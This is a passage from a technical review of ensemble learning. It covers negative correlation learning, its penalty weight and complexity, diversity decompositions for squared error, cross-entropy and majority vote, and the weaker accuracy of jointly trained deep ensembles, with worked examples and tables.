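The factor $1/M$ only rescales the learning rate, so Liu and Yao had been minimising a weighted version of the ambiguity decomposition without knowing it. Brown and colleagues attributed NCL's success to training each network on an objective that reflects its contribution to the ensemble's error more closely than its own squared error does.

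### Reading the gradient

Rearranged, the NCL gradient is a mixture of two residuals:

$$(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f) = (1-\lambda)(f_i-t)+\lambda(\bar f-t).$$

At $\lambda=0$ each network trains only on its own residual, independently of the others. At $\lambda=1$ every network trains on the ensemble's residual instead. This is joint training, in which the ensemble learns as one large network whose final layer takes a fixed average.

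Brown and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ensemble of five whose target is 4. One member predicts 8, and the ensemble predicts 3. Independent training gives this member a gradient of 4, so its prediction falls towards the target, but this also lowers the ensemble's prediction, which is already too low. With the penalty, the gradient is $4-5\lambda$, which changes sign at $\lambda=0.8$. Above that value, training raises the member's prediction, which brings the ensemble closer to the target even though the member's own error grows.

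The parallel form of Rosen's penalty, which Liu and Yao also tried, multiplies a member's residual by the sum of all the others' residuals. Its gradient is $(1-\lambda)r_i+\lambda M\bar r$, the same as NCL's except that the ensemble's residual is weighted $M$ times as heavily. With twelve members, a weight of 0.5 on this penalty gives the same balance between the member's and the ensemble's residuals as an NCL weight of about 0.92. Penalty weights from different papers therefore need a conversion like this before they can be compared.

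Another rearrangement makes NCL look rather different from its usual description. Using the decomposition to replace the members' average error in $L$ gives

$$2L = (\bar f-t)^2+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1M\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

For any $\lambda$ below 1, disagreement among the members adds to the loss. NCL encourages diversity only in comparison with independent training, which gives disagreement its full weight in the loss. That weight falls as $\lambda$ rises and reaches zero at $\lambda=1$.

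If every member could fit every training target exactly, the loss would therefore be smallest when all of them did so, and they would all give the same outputs on the training data. NCL produces diversity on that data only where the members are too limited, or too little trained, to fit the targets individually.

### How large the penalty weight can be

Liu's 1998 doctoral thesis restricts $\lambda$ to between 0 and 1 so that neither weight in the mixture is negative. This convention is sensible, but it doesn't show that a larger value would be harmful. Brown and colleagues looked for a firmer limit by examining the curvature of the loss.

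They consider members whose output is a weighted sum, $f_i=\sum_k w_{ki}\phi_{ki}$. Here the $\phi_{ki}$ are functions of the input, such as the outputs of a network's hidden units, and the $w_{ki}$ are the weights of its last layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for one of these weights is $[(f_i-t)-\lambda(f_i-\bar f)]\,\phi$. Increasing the weight by one unit raises $f_i$ by $\phi$ and $\bar f$ by $\phi/M$, so the second derivative is

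$$\frac{\partial^2 e_i}{\partial w^2} = \Big[1-\lambda\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)\Big]\phi^2.$$

At a proper minimum the loss has to curve upwards in every direction, which requires the bracket to be positive:

$$\lambda<\frac{M}{M-1}.$$

The limit is 2 for two members, 1.25 for five and about 1.07 for sixteen. The functions $\phi$ cancel, so the limit doesn't depend on the data or the size of the networks.

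If $\lambda$ is above the limit, the loss has no minimum, and training can only push the weights towards ever larger values. A $\lambda$ below the limit does not guarantee a minimum, because the result considers only one weight at a time. A surface can curve upwards along each axis and still curve downwards along a diagonal, where several weights change together. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and call the bound conservative; for joint optimisation, the limit is 1. The bound also does not concern error on new data, so a $\lambda$ that permits stable training may still be a poor choice.

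In their experiments, the test error fell almost steadily as they raised the penalty, up to a threshold where it rose sharply and the weights became enormous. The threshold was nearly the same for three data sets and for networks of different sizes. It was close to $\lambda=1$ in most cases, whatever the number of members, so the old convention was the better guide for small ensembles.

### The experiments of 2005

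Brown and colleagues used three regression problems. Boston Housing has 506 examples, and the task is to predict a neighbourhood's median house price from 13 features. The Friedman data set has 1,000 examples generated from a formula with added noise, and only five of its ten inputs affect the output. LogP is a pharmaceutical data set of 6,912 compounds, and the task is to predict how each one divides between an oily solvent and water, which affects how the body absorbs it.

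For the main comparison, they split each data set into five parts and tested on each part in turn, using 30 sets of random starting weights per part, for a total of 150 runs per setting. They used separate validation data to choose the penalty and for early stopping, which ends training when the validation error begins to rise. The baseline was a simple ensemble of the same networks, trained independently.

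On LogP, NCL could also be compared with other methods' results on the same split of the data. The ensemble had twelve networks with six hidden units each, and the penalty chosen by validation was equivalent to $\lambda=0.92$.

| Method on LogP | Mean squared error on test data |
|---|---|
| NCL, 12 networks | 0.587 (± 0.017) |
| Gaussian processes | 0.601 |
| Hierarchical mixture of experts | 0.658 |
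| Simple ensemble, 12 networks | 0.769 (± 0.015) |
| Predicting the average for every compound | 2.69 |

NCL improves on the simple ensemble by 24%, a difference far outside the 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Its lead over Gaussian processes, a statistical method that infers a smooth function from the training points, is smaller than NCL's own margin of error, so it is fairer to call them tied. NCL clearly beat the mixture of experts, which also consists of specialised models but learns how much weight to give each one for a given input.

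NCL was significantly better than both bagging and boosting on the Friedman data, and its lead grew as the ensemble got larger. On Boston Housing, both were significantly better than NCL. Brown and colleagues suggest that noisy data like Friedman's suit NCL, because the penalty weight lets the user adjust how closely the ensemble fits the data. They call this a hypothesis, and it is only a guess, because the comparison includes just one data set where NCL did better and one where it did worse.

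Network size had a more regular effect. NCL's advantage over the simple ensemble shrank as the networks gained hidden units, and on the Friedman and Boston data it grew with the number of networks. On LogP, adding networks increased the advantage when each had two hidden units, but not when each had six. Sixteen two-unit networks trained with NCL performed as well as a similar ensemble of six-unit networks. Brown and colleagues recommend at least ten networks, each with two to five hidden units, and $\gamma=0.5$ as a starting point.

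This pattern fits the form of the loss. A network with enough hidden units can get close to the training targets by itself, which leaves little residual error for the members to cancel. The number of units doesn't fully explain the pattern, however. On Boston Housing, an ensemble of five ordinary networks, each with 50 hidden units, improved only from 0.0319 to 0.0313, less than the margin of error. An ensemble of five radial basis function networks of the same size improved from 0.0263 to 0.0229, or 13%. Each hidden unit in a radial basis function network responds mainly to inputs near one point, so 50 of them may make a less flexible model than 50 ordinary units.

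### Penalty weight and model complexity

Eastwood and Gabrys, in *Lambda as a Complexity Control in Negative Correlation Learning*, interpret the penalty weight $\lambda$ as a control on how complex a function the ensemble can fit. Raising $\lambda$ takes the ensemble from a set of small models to a single large one containing all their weights, without changing the networks' design.

They tested this on four classification problems, with networks that still minimised squared error, using eight values of $\lambda$ and 25 runs for each setting. On an artificial problem with two overlapping classes, three networks of five hidden units did best at $\lambda=1$. With large enough networks, $\lambda=0$ was best and cooperation led to overfitting. The table gives the best combination they found for each problem, with their penalty weights converted to the scale used here.

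| Problem | Best $\lambda$ | Networks | Hidden units in each | Test cases misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disorders | 1 | 3 | 24 | 29.4% |
| Cancer cells | 1 | 10 | 20 | 6.9% |
| Artificial, two classes | 0.29 | 3 | 20 | 9.3% |
| Artificial, three classes | 0 | 3 | 60 | 11.8% |

Eastwood and Gabrys picked these combinations by their test error, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic. The best $\lambda$ values span the entire range and don't simply fall as the members get larger. For the liver data, the best combination was full cooperation among the largest networks they tried there. They couldn't explain some other results, including why network size made so little difference on the cancer data. The best $\lambda$ seems to depend on the match between the complexity of the whole ensemble and that of the problem, which is hard to know beforehand.

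### Overfitting and regularised NCL

An ensemble that acts as one large network can also overfit like one. A LogP member with 14 inputs and six hidden units has 97 adjustable weights. At $\lambda=1$, twelve such members form a single network with 1,164 weights, all adjusted to reduce the same residual. If a training target contains noise, the members can fit that noise together even if none of them could fit it alone.

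Sollich and Krogh had shown that some overfitting by individual members can be useful, because averaging removes much of the error it causes. This argument fails when the members overfit together, because the average itself is then fitted to the noise. Brown and colleagues recognized this problem and ended their paper by asking whether one should overfit the members or the ensemble.

Chen and Yao (2009), in *Regularized negative correlation learning for neural network ensembles*, attribute NCL's overfitting to a lack of regularisation, which adds a penalty for complexity, such as weight decay, to the loss. At $\lambda=1$ the NCL loss is only the ensemble's squared error on the training set, so nothing in it discourages fitting the noise. They also argue that choosing $\lambda$ by cross-validation, using error on held-out data, can't prevent the overfitting.

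Their remedy is to add a regularisation term for the whole ensemble. They then split the combined objective into one part per network, so that training can proceed much as in ordinary NCL. The strength of the regularisation must also be chosen, and they provide an automatic method that uses Bayesian inference to find suitable values from the training data. The regularised version performed better than plain NCL on both artificial and real data, especially when the noise was substantial.

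The 2005 experiments used early stopping, which gave some protection from overfitting by halting training before the networks had fitted all the noise. This regularisation doesn't appear in the loss, but it may partly explain why penalties so close to joint training worked well on LogP.

### Degrees of freedom

*Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (Reeve and Brown, 2018) gives an exact relation between $\lambda$ and complexity for one class of models. It measures complexity by degrees of freedom, which is how much the fitted value for each training example changes when its own target changes by one unit, summed over all the examples. A model that always predicts the mean of the targets has one degree of freedom. Linear regression with ten independent parameters has ten, and a model that reproduces all $N$ training targets has $N$.

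The result requires members with fixed basis functions: training can change the weights $w_{ki}$ in the sum above but not the functions $\phi_{ki}$. The best fit is then the solution of linear equations. Let $f_i$, $\bar f$ and $t$ now stand for lists of values over all the training examples, and let $P_i t$ be the best fit that member $i$ could achieve alone. Setting the NCL gradient to zero for member $i$ gives

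$$(1-\lambda)f_i+\lambda P_i\bar f = P_i t.$$

Averaging over the members, with $\bar P$ for the average of the $P_i$, leaves an equation for the ensemble alone:

$$\big[(1-\lambda)I+\lambda\bar P\big]\bar f = \bar P t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $\bar P$ has a set of eigenvectors, which are patterns in the training targets that it only shrinks. It multiplies pattern $k$ by a factor $s_k$ between 0 and 1, which is 1 if every member can fit the pattern and 0 if none can. The ensemble therefore reproduces a fraction $h_k$ of each pattern, and the degrees of freedom are the sum of these fractions:

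$$h_k=\frac{s_k}{1-\lambda+\lambda s_k},\qquad \text{df}(\lambda)=\sum_k h_k.$$

If two members have one parameter each, and their basis functions have a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.6 over the training inputs, the two factors are 0.8 for the pattern that the members largely share and 0.2 for the pattern in which they differ.

| $\lambda$ | Fraction of shared pattern | Fraction of differing pattern | Degrees of freedom |
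|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The ensemble has the complexity of a single member under independent training and of both members together under joint training. Most of the increase occurs at high $\lambda$. The step from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.31 degrees of freedom, while the step from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.03, so a search for the best $\lambda$ needs a finer grid near 1. The formula also shows that if all the members have the same basis functions, every $s_k$ is 0 or 1 and the penalty does not change the ensemble's prediction for any $\lambda$ below 1.

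Reeve and Brown call diversity a form of inverse regularisation. The phrase makes sense because the loss is the ensemble's squared error plus $1-\lambda$ times the ambiguity, which for these models is a quadratic function of the weights. Tikhonov regularisation (ridge regression) also adds such a function. Lowering $\lambda$ strengthens the regularisation, and raising it to 1 removes it.

With noisy targets, removing it entirely is never the best choice in this setting. Suppose the true function contains an amount $m$ of some pattern and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to it. An ensemble that reproduces a fraction $h$ of what it observes has an expected squared error on that pattern of

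$$(1-h)^2m^2+h^2\sigma^2.$$

At $h=1$ this equals $\sigma^2$. Reducing $h$ slightly lowers the second term in proportion to the reduction but raises the first only in proportion to the square of the reduction, so the total must fall at first. With $m^2=4$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the error is 1 at $h=1$ and 0.8 at $h=0.8$. Some $\lambda$ below 1 therefore always gives a lower error than joint training if there is noise and the members can fit at least partly different patterns.

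This is consistent with Chen and Yao's finding that tuning $\lambda$ does not cure overfitting, because $\lambda$ can lower the ensemble's degrees of freedom only to the average for its individual members. If a single member has enough parameters to fit the noise, the ensemble will fit some of it even at $\lambda=0$, whereas weight decay can reduce the complexity as far as the data require. Together, the results favour small members if $\lambda$ is the only control, and a separate regularisation term if the members are large.

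The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, because training changes their hidden units and therefore their basis functions. Reeve and Brown estimate the degrees of freedom numerically for deep networks.

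## From squared error to classification: which losses allow a decomposition

NCL's penalty comes from the ambiguity decomposition, which requires squared error and an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. Eastwood and Gabrys kept to those conditions in their classification experiments by training the networks to minimise squared error. Most classifiers now train on cross-entropy instead, which depends on the probability they give to the true class. People usually judge them by 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

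The identity fails for labels because the benefit of combining them depends on the right answer. Suppose three models label a photograph cat, cat and dog, and a majority vote returns cat. If the animal is a cat, the models' average error is 1/3 and the ensemble's error is 0, so voting lowers the error by 1/3. If it is a dog, the average error is 2/3 and the ensemble's error is 1, so voting raises the error by 1/3, even though the models disagree by the same amount in both cases.

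For a long time, researchers looked for a classification counterpart to the ambiguity. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten candidate statistics in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* and noted that diversity had no generally accepted definition. According to Wood and colleagues, no measure predicted how much an ensemble improves on its members better than the others did, yet new ones were still appearing almost twenty years later.

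### Deriving diversity from the loss

Wood and colleagues start with the loss and derive the measure of diversity from it. Write $\ell(t,f)$ for the loss of a prediction $f$ when the target is $t$. Over many training sets, a model makes many predictions for the same input. Their central prediction $f^\circ$ is the value that would have the lowest average loss if it were the target. For squared error it is the mean. Some losses then satisfy, for every target,

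$$E[\ell(t,f)] = \ell(t,f^\circ) + E[\ell(f^\circ,f)].$$

The bias is the loss of the central prediction, and the variance is the average loss of the predictions measured against the central one. The variance does not depend on the target. Noisy labels add a noise term, as before. For squared error, this bias is the squared bias of earlier sections.

We can also apply the equation to the $M$ members of one ensemble instead of many training sets. The central prediction is then the ensemble's prediction $\bar f$, and rearranging gives a general ambiguity decomposition:

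$$\ell(t,\bar f) = \frac1M\sum_i \ell(t,f_i) - \frac1M\sum_i \ell(\bar f,f_i).$$

The last step is to average this over training sets and split each member's expected loss into noise, bias and variance:

$$\text{expected ensemble loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Diversity is the expected value of the ambiguity term. For the earlier pair of members with mean predictions of 8 and 14, the average bias is 10, the average variance is 3 and the diversity is 10. The expected error is therefore 10 + 3 − 10 = 3, the same as under Ueda and Nakano's formula.

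The result requires that the loss have a bias-variance decomposition of this form and that the ensemble combine its members by the rule that matches the loss, because $\bar f$ has to be the central prediction. The matching rule makes the decomposition exact, but Wood and colleagues don't claim that it gives more accurate ensembles than other rules.

### Bregman divergences

The losses known to meet the first condition are mostly Bregman divergences. To construct one, choose a smooth curve $\phi$ that bends upwards everywhere, and draw its tangent at the prediction $f$. The divergence is the height of the curve above the tangent at the target $t$:

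$$B(t,f) = \phi(t) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(t-f).$$

The gap at the target between the curve $\phi$ and its tangent at the prediction is zero when the prediction equals the target and positive otherwise. With $\phi(f) = f^2$, a prediction of 0.3 and a target of 1, the curve has height 1 at the target and the tangent has height $0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.51$. The gap is 0.49, which is the squared error. Other curves give other losses, and most of these are asymmetric, so swapping the prediction and the target changes the value.

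Pfau proved the bias-variance decomposition for the whole family in a short note from 2013, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025). The ensemble version takes only a few lines. For any value $z$,

$$B(t,f_i) - B(z,f_i) = \phi(t) - \phi(z) - \phi'(f_i)(t-z).$$

Member $i$ appears on the right side only through the slope $\phi'(f_i)$, so averaging both sides over the members replaces that slope with the average slope. Let $z$ be the point $\bar f$ where $\phi$ has this average slope. The right side then becomes $B(t,\bar f)$, and the equation is the ambiguity decomposition.

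The proof also supplies the combination rule, which is to average the members' slopes and find the prediction with that slope. Wood and colleagues list the rules for common losses:

| Loss | Matching combination | Exact diversity term without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | Yes |
| Poisson loss, for counts | Geometric mean | Yes |
| Cross-entropy, for class probabilities | Normalised geometric mean | Yes |
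| Itakura-Saito loss, for positive quantities | Harmonic mean | Yes |
| Absolute error | Median | No |
| 0/1 loss | Majority vote | No |

The form of the diversity term also changes with the loss. For the Poisson loss, it is the arithmetic mean of the predictions minus their geometric mean. If two members predict 2 and 8 customers, the ensemble predicts the geometric mean, 4, and the diversity term is $5 - 4 = 1$. If 4 customers come, the members' average loss is 1 and the ensemble's loss is 0.

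### A two-class example with cross-entropy

Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 to the first of two classes. The curve for cross-entropy is $\phi(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, and its slope is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. The slopes at the two probabilities are 0.847 and 3.476. Their average is 2.162, which is the slope at a probability of 0.897.

The normalised geometric mean gives the same answer. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.97} = 0.824$ for the first class and $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.03} = 0.095$ for the second. Dividing each by their sum, 0.919, gives 0.897 and 0.103. For neural networks, this rule amounts to averaging the logits, the scores that each network computes before turning them into probabilities.

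The divergence that belongs to this curve is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$K(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

When the label is known, $a$ is 1 or 0 and the divergence is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. If the first class is true, the members' losses are 0.357 and 0.030, with an average of 0.194, and the ensemble's loss is 0.109, a gain of 0.085. If the second class is true, the average loss is 2.355 and the ensemble's loss is 2.271, so the gain is the same. The ambiguity term doesn't depend on the label. It is the average of the divergences from the ensemble's 0.897 to the members' 0.7 and 0.97, which are 0.112 and 0.057, and it also equals 0.085.

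To check the full decomposition, we need several training sets. Let the first class be certain, so that there is no noise, and let each of two members predict 0.7 or 0.97 with equal chance, independently of the other. The central prediction of each member is 0.897, so its bias is 0.1090 and its variance is 0.0846. The members differ half of the time, so the diversity is half of 0.0846, or 0.0423. The expected loss is then

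$$0 + 0.1090 + 0.0846 - 0.0423 = 0.1513.$$

Averaging the loss directly over the possible cases gives the same figure, 0.1513. Both members predict 0.7 a quarter of the time (loss 0.3567), both predict 0.97 a quarter of the time (loss 0.0305), and they differ the other half of the time (loss 0.1090). Adding more members of the same kind would raise the diversity towards the average variance, its upper limit, and lower the loss towards the bias.

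Wood and colleagues estimated these terms for ensembles of small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden units were much more diverse than networks with 100, but the larger networks formed a better ensemble because their average bias and variance were far lower.

### What changes when the ensemble averages probabilities

Many ensembles take the ordinary average of their members' probabilities. This is not the matching rule for cross-entropy, so the label-free decomposition no longer holds. The gain is now

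$$\ln\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities for the true class}}{\text{geometric mean of the same probabilities}}.$$

An arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean, so the gain can't be negative, but we need to know the true class to compute it. For the same two members, the arithmetic mean is 0.835.

| Prediction | Loss if the first class is true | Loss if the second class is true |
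|---|---|---|
| Members (average loss) | 0.194 | 2.355 |
| Normalised geometric mean, 0.897 | 0.109 | 2.271 |
| Arithmetic mean, 0.835 | 0.180 | 1.802 |

Averaging the probabilities gains only 0.013 when the first class is true and 0.553 when the second is. On inputs like this one, the geometric mean has the lower expected loss if the first class is true more than about 87% of the time, and the arithmetic mean does otherwise.

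Averaging probabilities can also make the ensemble's bias larger than the members' average bias. Wood and colleagues point out that the reduction in variance always makes up for any such increase, since the total gain is never negative.

### Why 0/1 loss has no label-free diversity term

For majority votes, Wood and colleagues define the effect of diversity as the members' average error minus the ensemble's error. This definition gives a decomposition for any loss, but only because the terms cancel by construction. The effect can be negative, and they prove that for 0/1 loss it must depend on the label, however the ensemble combines its members.

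Their proof is a single example. Suppose 60% of the members vote for class 1 and 40% for class 2.

- If the ensemble returns class 1, the gain is $0.4 - 0 = 0.4$ when class 1 is true and $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ when class 2 is true.
- If it returns class 2, the gain is $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ when class 1 is true and $0.6 - 0 = 0.6$ when class 2 is true.

With more classes, the ensemble could return a label that no member voted for, but the gain would still depend on the true label, so no formula that uses only the votes can equal it. A checker that objects to a fixed model's labels has a similar problem, because an objection helps only when the model is wrong.

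A label-free measure can still predict the gain well under some conditions. On MNIST, Wood and colleagues compared the diversity term from cross-entropy with the reduction in 0/1 error as they added networks to an ensemble. The squared correlation was 0.998 for small networks and 0.992 for larger ones. It was only about 0.59 when they fixed the number of decision trees at ten and varied their depth, because, as with the house-price trees, greater depth changes bias and variance as well as diversity.

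### Good and bad diversity

Suppose an odd number of ensemble members vote between two classes, and let $\delta$ be the fraction that vote against the majority on some input. If the majority is right, the dissenters are the members that are wrong. The average member's error is $\delta$ and the ensemble's error is 0, so voting lowers the error by $\delta$. If the majority is wrong, the dissenters are the only members that are right. The average member's error is then $1-\delta$ and the ensemble's error is 1, so voting raises the error by $\delta$.

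Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, call the first kind of disagreement good diversity and the second kind bad. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$\text{majority error} = \text{average member error} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}.$$

They explain the two terms by counting wasted votes. A correct vote is wasted if the majority would have been right without it, or if the majority is wrong. Good diversity means fewer wasted votes when the majority is right, and bad diversity means more wasted votes when it is wrong.

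The table shows four ways three voters, each right on 60% of cases, can distribute their errors. The top and bottom rows are Brown and Kuncheva's best and worst cases.

| Distribution of votes | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Majority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two are right in 90% of cases, none in 10% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two are right in 60%, all in 20%, none in 20% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Errors are independent | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.352 |
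| One is right in 60%, all in 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the second and fourth rows, the voters are equally accurate and disagree equally often, and every split vote has a single dissenter. But the majority is wrong three times as often in the fourth row. A penalty that rewarded any disagreement between labels would have the same value for both ensembles.

Under squared error, an ensemble can't be worse than the average of its members, but under classification error a majority vote can be. If the members' average error is below one half, the worst possible error of a vote among $M$ members is that average multiplied by $1 + \frac{M-1}{M+1}$, a factor that approaches 2 as $M$ grows.

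Brown and Kuncheva also simulated ensembles of up to 1,001 randomly drawn straight-line classifiers on a checkerboard pattern. Some ensembles came from a pool of 2,000 classifiers barely better than chance, and others from the best 2,000 out of 8,000. Ensembles from the weaker pool had more of both good and bad diversity. Voting improved them more, but they never became as accurate as ensembles from the stronger pool. Brown and Kuncheva suggest that an algorithm might increase good diversity while suppressing bad diversity, but they found it hard to recommend a way to do this.

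### Which losses have a clean decomposition

In 2023, Wood and colleagues described the exact conditions for an additive bias-variance decomposition as an open question. Heskes answers it for a large class of losses in *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025). He calls a decomposition clean if the noise depends only on the labels, the variance depends only on the predictions, and the bias is the loss between a central label and a central prediction.

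Among continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when the prediction equals the label, only g-Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition. Such a loss becomes an ordinary Bregman divergence when we apply the same reversible transformation, such as the logarithm, to both the label and the prediction.

The reason lies in how the label and the prediction interact. In every loss with a clean decomposition, they interact only through a product of a function of one and a function of the other:

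$$\ell(t,f) = h_1(f)\,h_2(t) + H_3(f) + H_4(t).$$

Suppose the only term of a loss that contains both the label $t$ and the prediction $f$ is a product $g(t)\,h_1(f)$, or a sum of such products when there are several outputs. Averaging the loss over many predictions then replaces $h_1(f)$ in that term with its average. A single central prediction whose $h_1$ equals that average can therefore replace all of them in that term, whatever the label is. Squared error has this form, because $(t-f)^2 = t^2 - 2tf + f^2$ and only $-2tf$ contains both $t$ and $f$. Absolute error, $|t-f|$, can't be split in this way.

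Squared distance, up to a transformation of this kind, is therefore the only symmetric loss with a clean decomposition. Heskes concludes that neither absolute error nor 0/1 loss can have one, which explains why earlier attempts each lacked some property of a clean decomposition. His theorem assumes a continuous loss, so it doesn't cover 0/1 loss, but the 60-40 vote above directly rules out a clean decomposition for that loss. He leaves decompositions of ensemble diversity to future work, but the central step of his proof needs only two equally likely predictions, so the same restriction should apply to a two-member ensemble.

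Some g-Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition when the outputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, but lose it when the outputs must be probabilities that add up to 1. Cross-entropy keeps its decomposition in both cases. Heskes also notes that all g-Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers. Choosing a more robust loss therefore means giving up a clean decomposition.

### Generalised negative correlation learning

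A training penalty is less restricted than a measure of diversity, because the labels are available during training. It doesn't need a label-free term.

Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik (2020), in *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling*, begin with an approximation that works for any loss with two continuous derivatives. They expand each member's loss around the ensemble's output $\bar f$, which is the average of the members' outputs. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The second-order terms suggest the objective

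$$\frac1M\sum_i \ell(t,f_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2M}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^{\top} D\,(f_i-\bar f),$$

where $D$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\bar f$. It weights disagreement by how sharply the loss curves there. For squared error, $D$ is constant, the higher derivatives are zero, and the objective is exactly that of NCL.

For other losses, the approximation assumes that the higher-order terms are small. That assumption can fail badly if the outputs are probabilities, because the third derivative of $-\ln p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. If the outputs are logits, the third derivative is bounded, and the approximation is good when the members' logits are close together. For the members that predict 0.7 and 0.97, the approximation gives 0.080, and the exact value is 0.085.

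The objective that Buschjäger and colleagues finally propose avoids the approximation:

$$\lambda\,\ell(t,\bar f) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac1M\sum_i\ell(t,f_i).$$

This form needs no second derivatives or assumption about the size of the remainder, and $\lambda$ has the same meaning as in NCL. As the paper points out, Webb and colleagues had already used this form for cross-entropy in 2019.

We can rewrite the objective as the members' average loss minus $\lambda$ times the diversity, defined in general as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. The objective therefore rewards exactly this quantity for any loss and any way of combining the members, even if there is no formula for it that doesn't use the labels. Training by gradient descent does require a loss with useful derivatives, which excludes 0/1 loss.

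If the ensemble averages logits and the loss is cross-entropy, the gradient has a familiar form. Let $p_i$ be member $i$'s list of class probabilities, $\bar p$ the ensemble's, and $t$ a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivative with respect to member $i$'s logits is

$$\frac1M\Big[(1-\lambda)(p_i-t)+\lambda(\bar p-t)\Big].$$

This is the NCL gradient with probabilities in place of predictions. It comes from an exact decomposition because averaging logits is the combination rule that matches cross-entropy.

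### Amended cross-entropy

Shoham and Permuter (2020), in *Amended Cross Entropy Cost*, started from the gradient and worked backwards. They assumed that each member should have the gradient in the square brackets above, but with $\bar p$ as the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities. They then integrated it while holding the other members' predictions constant, which gave the loss

$$e_i = H(t,p_i) - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j\neq i}H(p_j,p_i),$$

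where $H(a,b) = -\sum_c a_c\ln b_c$, summed over the classes. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The second rewards a member for giving low probability to classes that the other members consider likely, and it doesn't use the label.

The formula resembles NCL's, but it doesn't decompose the ensemble's loss. The cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities has a different gradient, so setting $\lambda = 1$ does not jointly train the ensemble that the method returns.

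The loss also has no lower limit. Suppose there are two members, the first of two classes is true, and the other member gives it a probability of 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a member that gives it probability $q$ has a loss of

$$-0.8\ln q + 0.05\ln(1-q),$$

which falls towards minus infinity as $q$ approaches 1. The penalty thus keeps pushing a member that is already right to become more confident. The push fades only as the other member becomes confident too.

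### Deep negative correlation classification

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, keep the arithmetic mean and decompose its cross-entropy exactly. Let $a_i$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to the true class, and $\bar a$ the average of these probabilities. The Bregman divergence for the curve $-\ln a$ is

$$d(a_i,\bar a) = \frac{a_i}{\bar a} - \ln\frac{a_i}{\bar a} - 1.$$

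Its average over the members equals the gain from averaging probabilities. For 0.7 and 0.97, with the first class true, the two values are 0.0147 and 0.0118, and their average is the 0.013 found earlier. The decomposition leads to the loss

$$e_i = -\ln a_i - \lambda\,d(a_i,\bar a).$$

The formula in the paper has a plus sign before the penalty, which would draw the members together. The minus sign here follows from the paper's own decomposition. With this sign, averaging $e_i$ over the members gives the same objective as generalised NCL when the ensemble averages probabilities. Zhang and colleagues add that the best $\lambda$ need not be 1, because training and test data differ.

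This penalty depends only on the probability of the true class, so it ignores disagreement about the wrong ones. Suppose two members assign three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), where the first class is the true one. The penalty is zero, and averaging the probabilities leaves the true class at 0.6. The normalised geometric mean raises it to 0.634, because each wrong class gets 0.3 from only one member. An ensemble that averages logits can therefore benefit from members that make different mistakes, even when they are equally sure of the right answer.

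## Deep networks: what diversity penalties cost in accuracy

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that training deep networks jointly to minimise the loss of their combined prediction usually gives a worse ensemble than training them separately, even though the combined prediction is what the ensemble returns. They used the generalised NCL objective, a weighted mixture of the members' average loss and the ensemble's loss, which runs from independent training at $\lambda=0$ to joint training at $\lambda=1$.

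They compared the two ends of this range on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each ensemble averaged the class probabilities of three to ten networks of the same design. The table gives the percentage of test photographs for which the ensemble's top prediction was correct.

| Members | Independent training | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
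| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.1 | 62.7 | -5.4 |
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.1 | 68.9 | -4.2 |
| 3 DenseNet | 70.6 | 60.8 | -9.8 |
| 10 ShuffleNet V2, half width | 61.0 | 53.4 | -7.6 |
| 5 ShuffleNet V2 | 68.6 | 62.0 | -6.6 |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.3 | 42.7 | -13.6 |
| 5 MobileNet V3 | 67.4 | 57.3 | -10.1 |
| 3 MobileViT | 61.3 | 54.7 | -6.6 |

Dutt and colleagues had reported an apparent exception, in which two forms of "coupled" training gave good results. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) showed that both were equivalent to independent training. One form averaged the members' losses, which is independent training by definition. The other averaged the logarithms of their probabilities and put the result into the cross-entropy without rescaling it into probabilities that add up to 1. If the members assign probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$ to the true class, that loss is $-\frac1M\sum_i\ln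 p_i$, which is again the average of the members' own losses.

### Learner collusion

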